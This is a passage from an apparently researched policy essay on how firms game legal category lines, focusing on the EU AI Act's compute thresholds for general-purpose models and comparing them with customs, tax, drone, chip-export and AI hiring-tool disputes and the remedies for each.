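| The same as the third, but all the synthetic text is public | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

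The last choice produces the same model as the third. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. That reason hardly applies to a company that generated the data itself. But publishing 5 trillion tokens to qualify for the exclusion would also give them to competitors. Using a weaker model to write the samples would probably make them worse.

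Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, so a small firm that adapts a model to legal research, for example, would usually not become a provider.

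The one-third rule leaves a gap near the upper threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the combined total is 1.19 × 10^25. But the first company stayed under 10^25 and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so neither is clearly responsible for a model with systemic risk. If the second company had worked on the first one's behalf, all the compute would have counted as the first company's. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could also argue that the second company had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

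A provider can also reduce its duties without changing the model's compute by releasing the model under a free and open-source license. This removes the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but the duties on copyright and training data remain. A license called "open source" does not qualify if, for example, it forbids commercial use or requires companies to pay once they pass a certain number of users.

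A provider can also keep its model off the European market by clearly excluding use in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product there, that company becomes the model's provider and would need technical information it may be unable to get.

### Loopholes and the case for counting compute

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined several of these techniques in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). They concentrated on four ways to maintain or raise a model's capabilities with less training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to train another, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

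The Commission's later guidelines deal with these unevenly. Expanding a small model doesn't help a developer stay under the threshold, because the compute used to train the reused parameters counts. Fine-tuning counts if the provider does it, but often not if a customer does. Reuse through distillation mostly isn't counted. Neither is compute used to answer questions, since the threshold covers only work done before deployment. A company can let its model reason for an hour about a single question, or write 100 answers and choose the best, without raising the training figure.

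LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also concluded that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the thresholds. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that the thresholds depart from the principle of technological neutrality and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds in a 2024 paper on training compute in AI regulation. They argued that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They considered it a better first filter than the other proposed metrics, but still an imperfect proxy, and warned regulators against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should determine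 which precautions to require.

Much of the criticism is compatible with this defense. A capability test would measure something closer to the danger, but a developer can't run it on a model it hasn't trained yet. A developer can plan its compute months ahead, which is why the EU can require notice before training finishes. The loopholes are a more serious problem. If a distilled model below the threshold is as capable as one far above it, a regulator that examines only notified models will miss it. Compute therefore works as a first filter only if the regulator can also find such models.

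### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. It reports its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains its calculation.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof. It can support its case with benchmark results but not with promises about safeguards, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

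This option matters more as the frontier advances. The European Commission says that "most advanced" is not a fixed level, so a model that led the field in 2023 might no longer qualify. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has a fairly good argument that the model is far behind the frontier. But the developer still has to notify the Commission, collect the evidence and meet the duties in the meantime.

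The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. This power is the main protection against distillation and the other loopholes. The Commission can use it to act against a single model without changing the threshold, much as American officials did with Nvidia's H20.

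Developers can still benefit from keeping a model under the compute threshold, even though the Commission can designate it. The extra duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but a model designated below it is subject to them only once the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A developer that keeps a very capable model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore sell it without the extra duties until officials noticed it, gathered evidence and designated it. Because companies replace their models every few months, this delay may last for most of the model's commercial life. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

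If a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, and it would be a heavy penalty for a startup.

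### Should the EU raise the threshold?

The number of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. In April, the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted 12. A month later, the website's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30. The lower figure is hard to believe, because Epoch had already identified over 30 such models by mid-2025. The true number is probably well above 30 now, since many developers no longer publish enough information for outsiders to estimate their models' training compute.

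Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models (90% confidence interval) would be trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected the number of new models exceeding this threshold to rise each year. They also considered a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

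France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although it expected enforcement to begin in August and tens more models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

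*Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. But the state of the art has changed in ways that support opposite amendments. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. He also said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold or add tests of capability. Regnier said such tests should supplement the threshold.

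Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match California's and exclude many models that are no longer remarkable. It would also exempt any capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below it, and let developers use ten times as much compute before reaching it. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady, but a developer planning a training run could not be sure whether its model would be covered, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold in the meantime. The rebuttal procedure already gives the EU some of the same flexibility, but it requires more paperwork from companies that are clearly behind the frontier.

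From 2027, California's SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether the legislature should change the law's definitions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

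On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers that the office expects companies to have checked by now whether they meet the criteria. The office has also opened a complaints channel and a whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to disclose that a training log contradicts a reported figure.

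By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about what their models had done in recent safety incidents and how the companies had responded (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither company could plausibly deny that its leading models exceed the threshold.

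The same issue of the newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. By early December, no fines or designations of models below the threshold had become public.

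### Has anyone trained to stay under a line?

No developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training to stay below 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 is the most plausible candidate, at about a third of the EU's upper threshold, but American chip controls and the cost of training gave the company enough reason to build an efficient model even without the Act.

The leading developers have little to gain from keeping their models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Their customers want the strongest model available, so a company that limited its flagship would lose far more in sales than it saved on evaluations and reports. Nvidia had more reason to keep its chips under the US export limit, because it largely couldn't sell chips above that limit in China. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can still sell it everywhere in Europe.

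The temptation to stay below the threshold is greater for a smaller company planning a run of perhaps 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It could cut the training text by a tenth, lose very little performance and avoid the duties for systemic risk. Such a decision would probably leave no public trace, because a developer need not tell the public how much compute it used. By contrast, DJI printed the Mavic Mini's weight on the drone, and Nvidia published its chips' specifications. The most useful evidence would be an internal plan for a larger run, written before anyone checked the threshold. The AI Office can now demand such documents from any provider, if it thinks to ask for them.

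## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies work

Nobody has yet found a developer keeping a model's training just under a compute threshold, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not begun to apply. So the evidence on how firms respond to legal categories comes from disputes under other laws.

| Dispute | What decided the category | What the firm changed | Who answered | Result |
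|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, 1958 | Whether it showed something living | Only its argument | Customs court | Higher duty |
| Restaurant puppets, 1987 | Human skill | Nothing | Maryland court | No tax |
| X-Men figures, 2003 | Appearance and story | Only its argument | Trade court | Lower duty |
| PlayStation 2, 2003 | Main use | Included BASIC, motive unknown | European Commission, customs committee | Video game heading |
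| Ford vans, 2019 | Design and expected use | Rear seats, removed after import | Customs, appeals court | Higher duty, later a settlement |
| AgiBot robots, 2025 | Range of possible uses | Nothing | Customs | Residual heading |
| Uber's Volvos, 2016 | The human's role | Its description | California DMV | Cars withdrawn, rules rewritten |
| Tesla's driving software | The human's role | Feature names | California DMV | Still Level 2 |
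| WHOOP wristband | The seller's words | Display and wording | FDA | Feature stayed on sale |
| Earkick chatbot | The seller's words | Wording | Illinois legislature | Ban of uncertain reach |
| DJI drones | A number | Weight | Japanese government | Lower limit |
| Nvidia chips | Several numbers | Link speed, then processing power | Commerce Department | New formula, then licenses |
| New York hiring tools | The human's role | Usually unknown | City and state officials | Few audits posted |
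| Air Canada chatbot, 2024 | Whose website it was on | Only its argument | Small-claims tribunal | Airline liable |
| Workday | The task employers delegated | Only its argument | Federal court | Undecided |
| Perplexity's assistant | Who entered the store | Used the customer's browser | Appeals court | Injunction lifted |

Firms that changed their products usually changed a feature that the test measured but customers cared little about. Ford's buyers did not want the rear seat, and WHOOP's subscribers got much the same reading after the display changed. Sony could not do this, because the PlayStation's category depended on the games people bought it for.

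When a product's category depended on how it was described, firms changed the description. DoNotPay, an American startup, had advertised a "robot lawyer" for more than four years. In January 2023 its chief executive offered $1 million to any lawyer who would use it to argue a Supreme Court case. He soon backed down, and the website began to call the product an "AI consumer champion", according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024).

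The table probably overstates how often officials notice when a firm changes category. It lists only disputes that reached a court, a regulator or a newspaper, so it misses firms that changed category quietly. Officials may never check the category a firm uses. Customs, for example, did not review most of Ford's entries.

### Products as bundles of characteristics

Economists have a theory of why products collect just below a legal line. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, treat each product as a bundle of characteristics, such as a car's carrying capacity and its style. Buyers differ in the mix they want, and competing firms will make any mix at cost. A government can't set a separate tax rate for every possible mix, so it picks one characteristic, *c*, and draws a line at some level *L*:

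tax rate = τ₁ if *c* ≤ *L*, and τ₂ if *c* > *L*

If the rate above *L*, τ₂, is higher than the rate below it, buyers who wanted less than *L* don't change what they buy. Those who wanted slightly more buy exactly *L* instead, and those who wanted much more pay the higher rate. Products therefore bunch at *L*, and nobody buys any just above it.

Suppose a city charges $1,000 for each delivery robot that can carry more than 50 kg. A buyer whose robot carries *s* kilograms less than she wants loses $10 × *s*² in usefulness. A buyer who wants 58 kg will choose a robot that carries 50 kg, because she loses only $640 in usefulness and avoids the $1,000 fee. The loss equals the fee at a shortfall of 10 kg, so all buyers who want between 50 and 60 kg will choose 50.

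If nine buyers each want a different whole number of kilograms from 51 to 59, they lose $2,850 in total and the city collects nothing from them. With a $250 fee, the gap would end at 55 kg, and only four of the nine would settle, losing $300 in total.

Gillitzer and colleagues collect real examples of products designed to avoid higher taxes. Arrow makers avoided an American tax on shafts of 18 inches or more by making them 17.9 inches long. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, so firms there developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats, the reverse of what Ford did.

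A government free to set any schedule would do better without a jump. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, describe sharp lines as places where small changes in circumstances bring large changes in legal treatment. The city could instead charge $100 for each kilogram above 50, up to $1,000. The buyer who wants 58 kg would then choose a 53 kg robot and pay $300. Her total cost, including the cost of the 5 kg shortfall, would be $550 instead of $640, and the city would collect some revenue.

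Gillitzer and colleagues find that when only two rates are available, a jump between them is generally still worth having, even though it distorts products. They would make the jump smaller than if nobody bunched, and put it where few buyers are likely to cross, perhaps at a mix of characteristics that people find unattractive.

This theory fits drones and chips well but WHOOP poorly. In the model, a buyer who moves to the side of a legal line with lighter burdens gets a different product, whereas WHOOP's customers mostly got different wording.

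### Putting the line where crossing is expensive

The United States moved a line in its company tax for this reason. The law taxes a corporation's profits twice, once when the company earns them and again when shareholders receive them, but taxes a partnership's profits once. Officials used to tell the two apart by four features, including central management and unlimited life. According to Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, taxpayers could manipulate all four at will. They paid lawyers and accountants to rearrange their businesses, and the government collected no extra tax.

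The Treasury then abandoned the four features and made the category depend, roughly, on whether investors could trade the company's shares publicly. A company that needs public investors can't easily give up public trading. But the change also created a problem, since some multinationals found ways to count as a corporation abroad and a partnership at home.

Weisbach criticizes officials who try to draw a line by finding the true meaning of a word such as "corporation". Such meanings need not relate to the purpose of a tax system, and they are least clear at the boundary. Judge Oliver found an adequate answer about a wind-up robot in dictionaries, but he could not have learned from them whether a 15-point difference in duty made sense.

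One approach in tax law is to choose the line that causes the least waste, including the changes people make only to avoid tax. Safety law needs a different calculation, because a change in behavior may be what lawmakers wanted, as with DJI's lighter drones.

### Firms that plan to change the law

Some companies would rather change the law than redesign a product to fit it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase for starting a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. They distinguish it from regulatory arbitrage, where a firm alters the form of a transaction but keeps its substance.

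Such firms often start selling while the law is unclear, try to grow "too big to ban" before officials respond, and ask their customers for political help. When New York's mayor proposed restricting Uber in 2015, the company added a button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait under his policy. Users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated firm can often create a legal gray area by arguing that lawmakers never had its business in mind. Levandowski's claim that supervised cars needed no permit fits this description. They add that a firm gains as much from a credible promise not to enforce a rule as from its repeal. WHOOP obtained something close to such a promise after appealing publicly to the health secretary, although nothing shows that the appeal caused the FDA's change of policy. Any remedy that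 depends on an official's discretion is open to the same pressure.

### Casey and Lemley against definitions

The law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley doubt that better drafting would help. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), they argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are varied and change quickly. Even careful definitions risk covering too much or too little, or soon becoming irrelevant. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) repeats their example of a 1980s computer-security statute under which many refrigerators are technically "federal interest computers". Casey and Lemley also warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might be one.

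Their first recommendation is to regulate conduct, or "verbs, not nouns". For cars, they write, "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior". Congress used a version of this approach in 2016 against software that buys up concert tickets. It restricted ways of getting around the tests that ticketing websites use to keep bots out, rather than defining a scalper's bot.

Casey and Lemley propose deciding case by case, using six functional criteria, when the law must tell robots from people or other machines. They call this "Turing's Razor", after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behavior. They think courts are generally better than legislatures at applying such criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

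The advice about verbs is useful, but the meaning of a verb can be disputed too. Employers in New York can argue about what "substantially assist" means, and Amazon's case against Perplexity depended on who had "accessed" its store. Rules about conduct also tend to apply only after something has gone wrong. If a company's car drives dangerously, a state can fine the company without deciding whether the car is autonomous. But if the state wants to require 50,000 miles of testing before sale, it has to say which cars the requirement covers.

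Their confidence in courts is in tension with Calo's survey, which found judges' ideas about robots increasingly outdated. The toy cases suggest that outdated ideas matter less when a judge can examine the object and its packaging.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and proposes relying mainly on general law, such as contract and liability for harm. Dickinson argues that statutes about particular technologies are brittle and that large companies shape them. Air Canada's case supports him, since the tribunal applied ordinary law on careless statements without having to define a chatbot. But Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him and how much money he had lost as a result. A job applicant eliminated by a biased score usually doesn't know what the score was or how it affected her, so she is less likely to sue.

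### Legal certainty and equal treatment

If a law requires companies to test certain products before selling them, a company needs to know beforehand whether its product is covered. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law and good legislative practice. The definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett agrees with Casey and Lemley that "AI" does not work as a definition of a law's scope. But he argues that leaving its meaning to courts does not solve the problem, because their decisions would have to meet the same requirements. He accepts that whether people prefer courts or statutes depends partly on legal tradition.

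Advance rulings can give a company certainty even when the legal definition is imperfect. *Walking a Fine Line* identifies them as one of four tools that tax authorities use, along with rulemaking, court-like decisions and licensing. Customs also offers advance rulings, but SoftBank waited more than two years for one on Pepper. A software company might replace its product several times in that period.

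Planners can also use a precise definition to work out exactly what to build. The US Treasury once wrote rules to separate corporate debt from shares. Weisbach recounts that someone designed a security that counted as debt under the rules, although no court would previously have called it debt. The Treasury withdrew every version of the rules before any took effect.

Equal treatment is a good reason to apply a test consistently. In the X-Men litigation, by contrast, two judges read the same marketing phrase in opposite ways. But equality can't determine where a line belongs. Weisbach considers three similar cases, A, B and C, where the law already treats A and C differently. Whichever of the two B is grouped with, it will be treated differently from the other. Similarly, a weight limit for drones separates nearly identical drones whether it is set at 250 g or 260 g.

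### Making the duties more equal

The dispute over dolls and toys ended when both had the same tariff rate, and no judge had to improve the definition. Hyundai likewise had no reason to contest the classification of its two robots while the duty on both was 2.5%.

AI law can copy this only in part. Equal duties for a spreadsheet and a hiring tool would either burden the spreadsheet's maker needlessly or leave applicants without protection. But lawmakers can narrow the gap between categories, as the cheaper robot fee did. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do this with an intermediate level of basic duties, below the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The drawback is that firms near the bottom of the scale must do some paperwork for products that may be harmless.

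### Testing what the product does

A test based on a product's main use worked against the PlayStation because nearly everyone bought it for games. Ford also lost partly because of evidence about how its vehicles were used. In both disputes, the seller could have changed the result only by losing customers.

A functional test works less well on a product without a main use. Customs struggled to name a single function for Pepper, and a general-purpose model has far more uses. The FDA also applied a functional test when it argued that a blood-pressure estimate is inherently medical. Under that test, relabeling would not have helped WHOOP, but the agency chose not to press the argument. Among honest firms, those that make simple, low-risk products, such as bathroom scales, are the most likely to be burdened by a broad functional test.

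### Combining several criteria

Casey and Lemley, and Schuett after them, favor definitions with several elements. Whether this reduces gaming depends on whether a product must meet all the criteria or any one of them. Suppose a firm can stop its product from meeting each of three criteria at costs of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, and that the changes are independent. Its cheapest way out is:

- if the law covers products that meet **all** three: the smallest of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃
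- if the law covers products that meet **any** of the three: *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃

The 2022 chip export rule covered only chips with both fast links and high processing power, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links. Under the 2023 rule, any of several combinations of features was enough to bring a chip under control, so Nvidia had to cut most of the H20's processing power.

Schuett suggests covering, for example, facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning (learning from labeled examples). This category is narrow and fairly clear, but a vendor could leave it by changing the technique. Techniques are also not always as easy to identify as he thinks. He contrasts a recruiting system built on "a simple statistical approach" with one built on supervised learning, but a logistic regression fitted to past hires is both. A definition that covers anything meeting one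 criterion is harder to escape, but it burdens firms that meet the criterion by accident.

### Designating individual products

Officials can also leave the general definition alone and regulate a product by name. The American government did this when it required a license for the H20, a chip that the formula had not covered. But it acted late and soon reversed the decision, and Nvidia, which had complied with the published rule, took a large loss on unsold stock.

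The European Commission has not yet used its power to designate models below the compute threshold. The designation procedure protects honest developers from arbitrary decisions but causes delay.

### Rules against circumvention

There is little evidence of how well rules about motive work. *Citroen* left an exception for disguise, but Judge Wallach did not rely on it, even with Ford's emails about scrapping the seats. The EU's fines for misclassifying a system to circumvent the AI Act also require proof of purpose, and nobody has tested them.

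Rules about observable facts look more promising. One of the gunstock rulings in the 1890s depended on the parts arriving together for one importer. The Commission's draft treatment of linked modules and the American rule on linked data centers use a similar idea, though both are too new to have a track record. Such rules can catch honest firms that connect systems for ordinary engineering reasons, but a rule about motive can burden honest firms too. A developer that trains a smaller model to save money may have to prove that the threshold did not influence its decision.

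### Registering claims to be outside the law

Every importer declares a tariff heading, so Customs had a record of Ford's claim even while nobody was checking it. New York requires no such declaration for hiring software. Employers that consider their tools exempt don't report this to anyone, so researchers could not calculate how many employers complied.

From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers to register systems with a listed high-risk use, including those they exempt through the high-risk filter. But a vendor that says its ranking tool isn't AI, or isn't for hiring, doesn't have to register it. Tesla's letters to the DMV suggest that a wider duty might make such claims easier to check. The letters put the company's position in writing, and anyone could compare it with what Musk told investors.

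A short statement is a small burden for an honest firm, but requiring one from every software seller would produce far more statements than officials could read. Registration also achieves little on its own. The Ford entries were on file for almost three years before Customs objected.

### Updating the definition

Casey and Lemley suggest frequent revision as a fallback, and governments have used it with some success. California removed the argument Uber had relied on, and the 2023 chip rule ended the advantage of slower links. But in both cases the firm had already operated under the old wording for months or years.

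Dickinson warns that procedural burdens can leave agencies unable or unwilling to revise their rules. The chip controls were slow to change even without such burdens, so procedure is only part of the problem. Agencies can also revise a rule's scope in favor of the firms they regulate, as California's privacy agency did for hiring tools after businesses complained about cost.

Honest firms lose some ability to plan when legal limits can change. When Japan lowered its drone limit, owners of DJI's lighter model lost their exemption but still had its weaker battery. A published timetable for reviews would reduce such surprises, but it would also help firms that design products to fall just under a limit estimate how long those products were likely to stay exempt.

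### Software can change after classification

Customs classifies goods as they arrive, and a judge can examine a sample years later. Software has no comparable moment for classification, because a vendor can update every copy overnight and an employer can change the weight of a hiring score in an afternoon. A product's legal category may even change without an update, as when a recruiter asks an office software assistant to rank résumés.

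These changes are also cheap. Ford had to fit and remove a seat in every van, whereas a software company can write one change and copy it at almost no cost. In the condition for when a change of category pays, *c* is then close to zero, so even a small saving justifies the change. The customs cases may therefore understate how readily software firms will redesign a product to change its legal category. They are a better guide to drones and chips, which an inspector can weigh or test.

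Mistakes in classifying AI systems are also harder to reverse. The government can refund an importer that paid too much duty on a toy. But if an unaudited ranker rejects a job applicant, the government can't easily get that person the job by later deciding that the ranker was high-risk.

Software has one advantage for investigators, because developers commonly keep old versions, test results and logs of what a system did, whereas Ford's contractors shredded the seats. An inspector who obtains these files could rerun last year's ranker on last year's applicants and see how much the score mattered. This is possible only if the firm kept them, and the AI Act doesn't require that for ordinary software.
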